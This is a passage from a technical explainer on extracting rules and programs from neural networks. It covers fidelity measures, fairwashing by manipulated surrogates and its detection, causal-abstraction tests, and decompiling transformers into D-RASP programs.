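| Breast tumours, staining subtype | 128, 16 | 94.7%, 48 | 92.3%, 4,141 | 93.0%, 22 |
| Breast tumours, tissue subtype | 128, 16 | 89.4%, 30 | 89.3%, 599 | 89.3%, 13 |
| Particle physics (MAGIC) | 64, 32, 16 | 87.4%, 396 | 81.0%, 5,143 | 85.4%, 58 |
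| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 94.6%, 1,485 | 86.4%, 263 | 94.1%, 151 |
| 26 letters | 128, 64 | 55.7%, 1,219 | 4.1%, 16,203 | 60.3%, 468 |

These results are historical, since the largest network had 248 hidden neurons and the experiments ran on a 2016 laptop. They still show that looking inside the network gained little on most tasks. On every task except the synthetic one, ECLAIRE needed two to ten times as many rules as simple querying but was at most two percentage points more faithful to the network, and on the letters it was less faithful.

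The MiniBooNE rules disagree with the network on one case in twenty, and with roughly 8,600 conditions they are still not readable. Many of ECLAIRE's rules also seem dispensable, since Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that using only half the training examples roughly halved the number of rules and lowered fidelity by no more than half a percentage point.

### Two methods from 2026

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) evolve rule sets to approximate a trained network. Their program keeps a population of 100 rule sets for 200 generations, recombining and randomly altering those that agree best with the network. In some runs it also favours sets with fewer conditions. They tested it on networks with 32 and 16 hidden neurons, trained on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data.

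Favouring short sets cut the average rule set from between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the data, to between 1.5 and 13.9. Accuracy barely changed and often rose. In one breast cancer experiment, sets averaging 1.5 conditions correctly diagnosed 94.7% of ordinary test cases. Rules this short are easy to use, but a rule with one or two conditions can hardly capture everything the network does with its inputs.

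*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) keeps the intermediate steps. Like DeepRED, it learns rules for each layer from the layer before, but it does not merge them. It writes them as an answer set program, a form of logic program in which one rule can refer to the conclusion of another, so the program grows only in proportion to the network.

Their small example is a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its program has six rules. The output is 0 if a neuron in the second hidden layer is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise. The second-layer neuron is in that range if a neuron in the first hidden layer is at most 0.223, which happens when both inputs are 0, or above 0.746, which happens when both are 1. A reader can follow this chain even though the neurons have no names, because each step leads back to two simple inputs.

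The experiments used synthetic data with ten inputs and networks with a single hidden layer of up to 128 neurons. When two inputs determined the answer, the best program was 94% accurate, compared with 96.3% for its network. When three inputs did, the program was 83.4% accurate and the network 91.9%. Trieu and Son acknowledge that such programs may be hard to inspect by eye, but they used one to count which hidden neurons appeared most often in the rules. They concluded that few of the neurons mattered and trained a new network with 10 instead of 128, which was 92.1% accurate.

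### What a fidelity figure can hide

Suppose a bank's network flags 100 of 10,000 payments as suspicious. The rule "never flag a payment" agrees with the network on the other 9,900, so its fidelity is 99%. Another rule flags 90 of those 100 payments and another 150 that the network lets through. It disagrees with the network on 160 payments, so its fidelity is 98.4%, although it is far more informative about what the network flags.

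The difference appears when fidelity is measured separately for payments the network flagged and payments it did not. The first rule agrees with the network on none of the flagged payments and all of the others. The second agrees on 90% of the flagged payments and 98.5% of the others.

The tissue-subtype task in the table above has this problem. One subtype accounts for 91.3% of the tumours, so a rule that always predicts it is 91.3% accurate, slightly better than the network's 91.2%. The network is wrong about 8.8% of tumours, so it must predict the common subtype for at least 82.5% of all tumours. The constant rule therefore has a fidelity of at least 82.5%, which makes the 89% fidelity of all three methods hard to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues recommend AUC here, a score that is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation, however rare one class is. ECLAIRE's rules scored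 77.4% and the network 88.4%. But AUC compares the rules with the true subtypes, so it does not measure how well they imitate the network.

As with the iris network and its tree, two models with similar accuracies may not agree case by case. Trieu and Son nevertheless define fidelity by comparing the program's accuracy with the network's, so the program's 94% counts as a close match to the network's 96.3%. The two could disagree on anywhere from 2.3% of cases, if the program repeats all of the network's errors, to 9.7%, if they never err on the same case.

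Disagreements can also add up along a chain of models that each imitate the one before. Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bern2Edge*, train a small "student" network to imitate a larger one and then extract rules from the student, which lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. If a student agreed with the original on 97% of cases and the rules agreed with the student on 97%, the rules could disagree with the original on up to 6%.

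### Unfamiliar cases and changing rules

In one experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues tested performance outside the training data by training the networks on only the middle 80% of the data and setting aside cases with extreme values. On ordinary breast cancer cases, the network was right every time and the rules were right 94.7% of the time, so the rules' fidelity to the network was also 94.7%. On the extreme cases, the network's accuracy dropped to 75.9% but the rules were still right 90.9% of the time, so the rules must have disagreed with the network on at least 15% of these cases.

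Kodavanti and colleagues count the rules' greater accuracy as a success, and it is one for anyone who wants to replace the network. But the rules mislead a doctor who wants to know what the network will do with an unusual tumour, because they often give the right diagnosis where the network would give the wrong one.

Adding artificial cases does not necessarily solve this. When Kodavanti and colleagues evolved rules without the original data, using values drawn at random from each input's full range, accuracy on ordinary heart cases fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. They suspect that the search used the rules' few conditions to match the network in regions where it had little training data and behaved erratically. A short rule set cannot match the network everywhere, so the choice of sample determines where the rules will be wrong.

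The rules can also vary widely between splits of the data for the same task. In the synthetic task with two relevant inputs, the updated DeepRED produced 9,150 rules on average, with a standard deviation of 16,010 across the five splits. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the decision trees, which can change a great deal when the training examples change a little, and to the substitution, which multiplies these changes. The number of rules varied much less with ECLAIRE, which averaged 87 with a standard deviation of 16. But when Trieu and Son ran ECLAIRE on a different network for the same task, its rules were 99.5% accurate on one split and about 65% on another.

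Even rule sets that always give the same answers can give different reasons for them. If income and education rise together in a lender's data, one run may produce a rule about income and the next a rule about education. Both runs would pass the test of consistency, but a rejected applicant would get different advice depending on which rules the lender used.

### Must an imperfect explanation be wrong?

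Rudin argues that users cannot fully trust a surrogate as an explanation because they do not know which cases it gets wrong, and that it therefore gives them no good reason to trust the network. She suggests calling surrogates summaries or trends, not explanations, and would prefer models that are interpretable from the start.

But users who can query the network can find some of a surrogate's errors by checking whether both give the same decision for a particular applicant. Even if the decisions match, the rules may give the wrong reason. They might reject someone for earning less than 20,000 when the network rejected that person because of their postcode. To check the reason, the user would have to raise the income in the application, resubmit it and see whether the network's decision changes. Surrogates are therefore safer as a source of hypotheses to test on the network than as a final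 account of a decision.

A common reply to Rudin is that science relies on approximations all the time. The philosopher Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), compares surrogates to idealized scientific models, which help people understand their subject even though they misrepresent it. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the law still explains why a sealed container may burst when heated.

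The comparison with the ideal gas law works better for surrogates whose limits are known. Physicists know that the law works well at low pressure and fails near the point where a gas turns liquid. A fidelity of 94% is a single average, so it doesn't show where the rules fail. Researchers could often find out, since querying a network is much easier than running physical experiments.

The purpose of the explanation matters just as much. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. A rule that mentions snow would be a valuable warning even if it matched the classifier only 85% of the time, because a developer could then test the classifier on wolves without snow. But an explanation that holds for most prisoners is of little use to someone who has been refused parole if it is false in their case. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva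 (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, share Rudin's concern about such uses, warning that incorrect explanations "can and will mislead human decision makers".

A surrogate can be good enough for a stated purpose and range of cases, as long as someone has measured its errors on those cases. Rudin's argument is strongest where every decision needs a correct reason.

### Fairwashing

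The errors described so far were accidental, but Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a company could also choose them deliberately to make an unfair model look fair. They trained black-box models on two real data sets, one about income and one about reoffending, and measured unfairness as the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions. Their program, LaundryML, then searched for short rule lists that agreed closely with the model but had a smaller gap. It found some that were considerably less unfair than the models they were supposed to explain. The method also worked for explanations of individual decisions.

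A rule list can hide a network's unequal treatment of a minority with little loss of fidelity. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of whom belong to a minority, and its network approves 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority. A rule list copies every decision except that it approves 200 more minority applicants. It now approves 60% of both groups, which removes the gap, but it disagrees with the network on only 200 of 10,000 cases. Its fidelity is therefore 98%, higher than that of any surrogate in the tables above. In general, the loss of fidelity can be as low as the gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population, so the smaller the minority, the easier it is to hide how the network treats them.

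In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji and colleagues found that such explanations also worked for people outside the sample used to build them, and that an explanation made for one model could be used for another. Testing the rules on new cases is therefore not enough to expose the deception. In *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi and colleagues proposed comparing fidelity between groups instead, and found that the differences were significantly larger for deliberately manipulated surrogates than for honest ones. In the lender's case, the rules agree with the network on 100% of the majority but only 80% of the minority.

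This check requires the network's own decisions, and an auditor who has them can find the unfairness by comparing the two groups' approval rates, without a surrogate.

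## Does a rule set with the same outputs show how the network computes?

A rule set that agrees with a network on every input may still reach its decisions by different steps, like the two programs that add the whole numbers from 1 to n. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher Quine (1970) imagined two grammars of English, one modelled on Latin and one modern, that allow the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the Latin-style grammar and boys at another learn it from the modern one, but they all end up sounding alike.

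Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only half of them. Quine treats fitting as a matter of "true description" and guiding as a matter of "cause and effect". Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides them, because in Quine's strict sense a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it.

The linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that native speakers unconsciously have one system of rules in mind, so that one of two equivalent grammars can be right and the other wrong. Quine asked what evidence could show this. Lists of acceptable sentences cannot, because equivalent grammars allow the same sentences. The evidence would have to be some other observable difference, such as which ways of transforming a sentence speakers accept.

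A rule set that gives exactly the same outputs as a network fits it in Quine's sense. Since a network cannot state its rules, they could guide it only in something like Chomsky's sense. But researchers can run a test on networks that linguists could not run on speakers, by changing a value inside the network and seeing what happens to the output.

The function XOR ("exclusive or") shows what such a test has to detect. It outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is 1. One procedure for computing it checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another checks whether only x₁ is 1 and whether only x₂ is 1, then outputs 1 if either is true.

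| x₁, x₂ | At least one | Both | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The procedures always give the same output, but they share no intermediate result.

### Rules as approximations

A network might also follow no such procedure. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Smolensky argued that symbolic rules describe networks only approximately. In his view, the numbers inside a network correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use for a task, and rules capture the coarse behaviour that results. Networks satisfy "soft constraints" instead of interpreting hard rules. A soft constraint favours a result without requiring it, as a weight does when it raises or lowers a neuron's sum. An i-or rule is more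 like a soft constraint than a MYCIN rule is, since no single condition decides whether an i-or rule fires.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn defended symbolic accounts of the mind. *Connectionism and the language of thought* rejects their argument, which it summarizes as a dilemma. If a network only associates states that have no internal structure, it cannot explain much of human thinking. If its states do have structure, the network merely implements a symbolic process and adds nothing to our understanding of thought at the symbolic level. To settle whether a particular network implements a particular set of rules, we need a testable definition of "implement".

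### Swapping values between inputs

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose a definition under which a network implements an algorithm only if the two correspond causally. They call an algorithm that meets this requirement a causal abstraction of the network.

We can try this on the network from the discussion of decision trees, y = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1), where s = x₁ + x₂. If the inputs are 0 or 1, it computes XOR. The test of the "at least one, but not both" procedure goes as follows:

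1. Map each intermediate result to a part of the network. Here "at least one" is true when the neuron ReLU(s) is above 0, and "both" is true when ReLU(s − 1) is above 0.
2. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
3. Run it on the base again, but replace one neuron's value with the value it had on the source.
4. Make the same swap in the procedure, and check whether the two outputs agree.

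With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the neurons' values on the base are 2 and 1, so the output is 2 − 2·1 = 0. On the source, ReLU(s − 1) is 0, and copying this value into the base run changes the output to 2. In the procedure, "at least one" is still true but "both" is now false, so it outputs 1. If we read any network output above 0.5 as 1, the network and the procedure agree. They also agree on every other swap of a single neuron between two inputs.

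The "only x₁ or only x₂" procedure fails for this network because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give both neurons the same values, so the hidden layer doesn't show which input was 1. The procedure passes for a different network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which has one neuron for each of the procedure's intermediate results. The "at least one, but not both" procedure fails for that network, because both neurons are 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The test can therefore distinguish two networks with identical outputs, which is the kind of evidence Quine wanted.

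The swap that produced a 2 also illustrates Smolensky's point. The logical procedure predicts the output only after rounding, whereas the numerical procedure "count the 1s, and subtract 2 if both inputs are 1" predicts the 2 exactly.

Training rarely gives each variable its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Researchers could not match this algorithm's variables to sets of neurons, but they succeeded after rotating the space of the layer's values, which allowed a variable to correspond to a direction such as the sum of two neurons.

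A program learns the rotation and uses it to convert a layer's values into new coordinates. It swaps some of these coordinates between two inputs, converts the result back and runs the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

### When the map does the work

A rotation is a simple map, and the test depends heavily on keeping it simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, however complex, every algorithm passes the test on every network, given five assumptions:

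- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, some setting of the neurons leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

A modern network can easily meet these conditions. The proof works because each input produces distinct values in a layer. A complex enough map can therefore act as a lookup table that identifies the inputs involved and returns neuron values that produce the output the algorithm predicts. Such a match is always available, like the two-rule base that exists for any classifier, so we learn nothing about a particular network by finding one.

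Sutter and colleagues showed in experiments that programs can learn such maps. On the task with two pairs, where guessing scores 50%, the most complex map scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

They also tested language models of the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben were at the station, and Ben gave a ticket to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm stores the order in which the names recur and uses it to pick the answer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a complex map, the algorithm matched models of every size, and it scored 100% on models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the map must have supplied the algorithm.

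The largest model began to learn the skill around training step 3,000. The complex map scored almost perfectly from the start, while the score of a linear map, which can only form weighted sums, rose roughly in line with the model's performance. This is a reason to trust linear maps more, though Sutter and colleagues concede that they cannot formally justify this intuition.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose someone adds a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female, and connects it to nothing, so the model's behaviour stays the same. A linear map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined coordinate makes it look as if the model uses "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman". They found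 a map with this effect in the real model Pythia-1B, without adding anything to it.

The other case is harder to dismiss because researchers had seriously proposed the algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might do so by storing whether to carry a 1. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model stores the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations did not produce this change reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map did. Deleting the two dimensions that the map used lowered accuracy only to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed them for addition, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The result also does not rule out that the model stores the carry in some other way.

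### Many explanations for one network

Several explanations can pass as valid even for tiny networks that compute simple functions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways.

They first searched the network for circuits, subsets of its neurons and connections that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. On average, they found 535.8 ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that passed the swap test perfectly. Both algorithms passed, with 159 different mappings in total.

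The larger number is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit that computes XOR on its own may not drive the output of the full network, and the count includes every combination of circuit and interpretation. The 159 mappings are a more serious problem because they passed a causal test. Some of them place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but the two algorithms also involve different steps.

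As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping that passed. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons, but only up to four gates.

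Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they have found alternative circuits there as well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs used to search for circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable, which suggests that some of the variety is harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst has to make and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternatives are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

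### How to choose

The most common response is to restrict the map to linear functions. The rationale is that each neuron reads a weighted sum of the previous layer, so the network can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. But Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store a sequence of symbols in a form no linear map can separate. A linear test would miss the algorithm in those networks, and the carry example shows that it can also find an algorithm that the network does not need.

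Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node. There may also be no single simplest explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two equally minimal explanations that mirror each other, so any criterion that treats mirror images alike ranks them equally.

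Geiger and colleagues accept that, with no limit on the map, almost any network implements almost any algorithm, but they argue that not every such claim explains something. For example, they describe a circuit for the task with two pairs in which one gate computes the whole answer, while another records whether the first pair matches but doesn't affect the output. Under a suitable map, this circuit implements the algorithm that compares the pairs separately, although few people would say that it works that way.

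For them, a good explanation also predicts what the network will do in new situations. A child who compares pairs of shapes by checking whether they are the same should also manage with pairs of arrows. This requirement rules out some false matches. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their complex map on names absent from its training, it scored low. But testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough, because the misleading maps in *Parasite Features* also worked on test sentences that the program had not seen. Deleting the supposed variable is a useful further check.

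Another option is to accept several explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different points but make the same predictions, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks could coexist similarly. This is reasonable when the explanations agree about what matters to the user. The logical and numerical accounts of the XOR network can both be right, because one is a rounded version of the other. Accepting several explanations is less satisfying when someone wants to know whether a lender's network relied on an applicant's postcode, and it did according to one explanation but not another.

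### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, address the easier question of whether two networks work the same way, without having to identify how either one works. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To estimate this, their program makes variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's internal values are closer, up to a linear transformation, to those of its own variant or those of the other network. The score is near 1 if the other network is closer about half the time, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

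They tried it on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for pairs where one sorts and the other counts, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

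On the task of completing sentences with the right name, the averages were 0.73 and 0.92 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. Researchers could therefore study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the result to one with 2.8 billion. However, using the method requires knowing which components are irrelevant, so someone must already have found a circuit, and different searches can find different ones.

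### Testing fuzzy rules and trees

Exact fuzzy rules and trees are computed from the network's weights, so their construction provides the mapping to the network, which the explanations above require a search to find. But each translation corresponds to only some of the network's parts.

The i-or rules of Benítez and colleagues match the network neuron by neuron. Each hidden neuron has an antecedent whose firing strength equals the neuron's output, and replacing that value with the one from a different input changes the result by the same amount in both models. The match is weaker inside the antecedent, which turns each weighted input into a degree of truth, whereas the network adds the weighted inputs directly. The translator also chooses which input to combine with the bias, and nothing in the network corresponds to that choice.

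The rules in Kolman and Margaliot's rule base are not steps in the network's computation. The degree to which a weighted sum is positive corresponds to one neuron, but a rule's firing strength is a product that the network never computes. In the earlier example with two neurons, if we switch off one of the four rules and leave the others firing at 0.3655, 0.1345 and 0.1345, no pair of neuron values could produce those four strengths.

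A tree records whether each ReLU neuron is on, but not how large its output is. In the earlier network y = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1), now with inputs of any size, both neurons are on at s = 1.5, and the network and the tree both give 0.5. If we replace the value of ReLU(s − 1) with its value at s = 0.5, which is 0, the network gives 1.5. The tree also gives 1.5 if we change the answer to the matching test from yes to no. But if we use the neuron's value at s = 3, which is 2, the network gives −2.5. The neuron is on at both s = 1.5 and s = 3, so the answer to the test is still yes and the tree still gives 0.5.

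Removing impossible branches causes another mismatch. If we set ReLU(s) to 0 while ReLU(s − 1) stays at 0.5, the network outputs −1, but the tree has no branch for that combination and outputs 0. In deeper networks, the tree also rewrites the tests for later neurons in terms of the original inputs, so it no longer shows that one neuron affects another.

A surrogate built only by querying the network, such as a TREPAN tree, doesn't include a mapping from its tests to the network's internal states. Anyone claiming that those tests are steps in the network's computation would have to search for a mapping, and a flexible enough search could find one even if the claim were false.

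## Can transformers and other sequence models be rewritten as rules or programs?

Most of the networks discussed so far take a fixed number of inputs, so a rule can refer to each input by name. Sequence models, including language models, accept strings of any length, so a translation of a sequence model must too, as an automaton or a program does.

### Recurrent networks and finite automata

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each symbol. For example, two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", are enough to tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s. The automaton switches state at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0. DeepRED needed 128 rules to do the same task for strings of eight digits, and those rules do not apply to a string of nine.

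A recurrent network also carries a state from one symbol to the next, but its state is a list of continuous hidden values. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, clustered these values by dividing each hidden neuron's range into equal intervals. They treated each cluster as a state, recorded which cluster the network moved to after each symbol, and merged states that always led to the same answers.

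John Kolen had already objected in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that the automaton can be an artefact of how the observer divides up the values. Suppose a network has one hidden value h, which starts at 0 and becomes (h + x)/2 after each symbol x, where x is 0 or 1. Then h is at least 0.5 after every 1 and below 0.5 after every 0. An observer who cuts the range in half finds two states, which record the last symbol. Cutting it into quarters gives four states, which record the last two symbols, and cutting it into eighths gives eight. If the network's answer depends only on whether h is at least 0.5, merging equivalent states reduces all of these to the same two states. The two-state automaton gives the right answers but leaves out the network's memory of earlier symbols.

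The method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) does not fix the partition in advance. It builds an automaton by querying the network on chosen strings, then compares the automaton with a coarse partition of the network's hidden values. When the two classify a string differently, it runs the network on that string to find out which is wrong, then corrects the automaton or refines the partition. Some of the strings exposed errors in networks that had scored perfectly on their test data. The method does not prove that the automaton is equivalent to the network, because the automaton and the partition can match each other while both are wrong about the network.

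Automata are a poor match for transformers, the design behind today's language models. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* that attention, the transformer's central mechanism, allows patterns that traditional formalisms like automata cannot capture. For example, finding the most frequent character in a string requires counts that can grow without limit, which an automaton with a fixed number of states cannot keep.

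### A programming language for transformers

A transformer processes text as a series of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and predicts the next one. At each position it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as the sum of one list for the token and another for its position. Each layer adds to the stream in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, weighting some more than others. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network with one hidden layer of neurons, processes each position separately.

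In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate these steps. Other researchers later wrote a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tried to extract RASP programs from transformers they had trained in the ordinary way.

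Their dialect, D-RASP, has two starting variables. One records which token stands at each position, and the other records the position's number. A program then builds new variables with four operations:

| Operation | What it computes | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| select | a score for each pair of a position and an earlier one (or itself) | attention scores |
| aggregate | a weighted average of a variable over the positions so far, with weights based on the scores | what an attention head passes on |
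| element-wise operation | any function of the variables at one position | MLP |
| project | a score for each possible next token | output layer |

A select line scores an earlier position s against a position i as q(i)ᵀA k(s), where A is a matrix and q(i) and k(s) are the values at the two positions. When both variables are tokens, the score is one entry in a table with a row and a column for each token. Aggregate turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 using the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

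The fuzzy rules and the trees could not avoid conditions about unnamed weighted sums, but a table in a D-RASP program can have rows labelled "a", "b" and "c".

### The exact program

Huang and colleagues prove that any transformer built like GPT-2 has a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs, as long as its layer normalization is linear. Layer normalization subtracts the mean from the numbers in the residual stream and divides them by their standard deviation, which is not a linear step because the standard deviation changes with the input. The theorem assumes that multiplying by a fixed number would have the same effect as this division.

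The program has a separate variable for each path that information can take through the attention heads. For a model with one layer and one head, the program has 13 lines. The head can carry forward either tokens or positions, which gives two new variables, and the MLP gives a third. Four select lines produce the attention scores, because each of the two positions being compared can contribute its token or its number.

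Each additional layer can use all the variables from the layers below, and its select lines pair each variable with every other. By Huang and colleagues' count, a model with one layer of four heads needs 56 lines, and a model with four such layers needs 16,201,616. By their formula, five layers would need about 1.6 billion lines, and GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10³². The width of the residual stream doesn't affect the number of lines, unlike in earlier translations of transformers into logic, which usually have one formula for each number in the stream.

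The exact program also leaves part of the network untranslated. An element-wise operation can contain any function, and the theorem uses the model's own MLP as that function. Similarly, the two-rule version of a classifier put the entire network into the condition "h(x) is positive".

### Pruning the program

Huang and colleagues then look for a small part of the program that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour:

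1. Attach an adjustable gate to each input of each operation, and train the gates to close as many inputs as possible while keeping the predictions close to the model's. A closed gate replaces the input with zero or another constant.
2. During the same training, replace each layer normalization with its linear version.
3. Try to replace each remaining matrix or function with one from a library of simple operations, such as "same token" or "one position earlier".
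4. If nothing in the library fits a matrix, push its entries towards whole numbers and zeros. If nothing fits an MLP, examine what it does with sample inputs.

Writing out 16 million lines first would be impractical, so the software unfolds the program in stages and initially prunes whole groups of lines.

For the task of finding the most frequent character, the 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line program both shrink to three lines:

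1. a = aggregate(token)
2. scores = project(a)
3. prediction = softmax(scores)

The string "cacbc" has seven tokens when a marker is added before it and a separator after it. No select line remains, so the aggregate line weights every position equally and returns each token's share of the string, which is 3/7 for c and 1/7 each for a and b. The project line converts these shares into scores and gives the most frequent character the highest score. For example, if its matrix multiplied each character's share by 14 and ruled out the markers, c would score 6 and the others 2. Softmax would then give c a probability of 96%.

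This result is much better than any of the exact translations in earlier sections. A reader can follow the program by hand, it is written in terms of characters, and it shows why the model works on strings longer than those in its training data. It also yields the testable prediction that the model's output will be least certain when two characters are almost tied.

### Copying, sorting and matching brackets

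Several of the other programs are almost as clear. One model copies strings that have no repeated tokens. Its program first labels each position with the token just before it. To continue copying "dbac" after writing "b", it finds the position labelled "b" and outputs the token there, which is "a". Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models and had proposed it as the RASP solution to the copying task.

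A program for sorting numbers gives the most attention to the smallest number that is larger than the current one. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, it moves from 4 to 9 to 10 to 15. After 15 no larger number remains, so attention spreads over many positions and the program ends the list. The library had no match for the MLP's function, so Huang and colleagues worked out what it does from twelve sample inputs. Their account of that line is therefore less certain than that of the lines made of library operations.

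Another program checks brackets that may nest up to four deep. The rule requires a count, but averages over the string give only the shares of opening and closing brackets. The model therefore also uses the marker at the start of the string, which occurs exactly once, so its share is always that of a single token. The program allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the marker's share. After the marker and four opening brackets, both values are 4/5, so the program does not allow a fifth.

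Closely related tasks gave less tidy results. Programs for brackets nested up to 2 or 12 deep weight the opening and closing brackets unequally, which makes the algorithm more complicated. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, two models yielded different programs. One uses an MLP to record every group of three tokens, and the other uses only attention.

### What a 90% match means

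Huang and colleagues trained their models on strings of up to 50 tokens and then tested them on strings of 51 to 150. A model that still does its task on the longer strings has length-generalized. Other researchers had conjectured that transformers manage this on tasks that have short RASP programs. The results fit that conjecture fairly well:

| | Length-generalized | Decompiled | Did not length-generalize | Decompiled |
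|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

"Decompiled" means that the program made the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of random strings of up to 150 tokens. Huang and colleagues chose this threshold by common sense and picked the shortest program that met it. They call the three-line programs "equivalent" to the original ones, but in the terms used here they are surrogates, and match accuracy is their fidelity. The theorem provides an exact equivalent only for a model whose layer normalization is exactly linear, and only before pruning.

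The threshold is also stricter for some tasks, because a string counts as a match only if the program agrees with the model at every position that matters. A copying program that made independent errors at one position in 1,000 would match the model on only about 90% of 100-token copies. Finding the most frequent character requires one answer per string, so a program at the threshold disagrees with the model on one answer in ten.

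The failures are harder to interpret. A model that breaks down beyond 50 tokens may give erratic answers on longer strings, and the program has to reproduce those too. When Huang and colleagues required a match only at the training lengths, they could decompile some of the models that had not length-generalized, but not others. So the zeros in the table are partly due to the test's requirement of a match on longer strings, although some of these models do seem to lack a short program. Five models that length-generalized could not be decompiled either. One of them, for brackets up to three deep, failed when its layer normalization was made linear.

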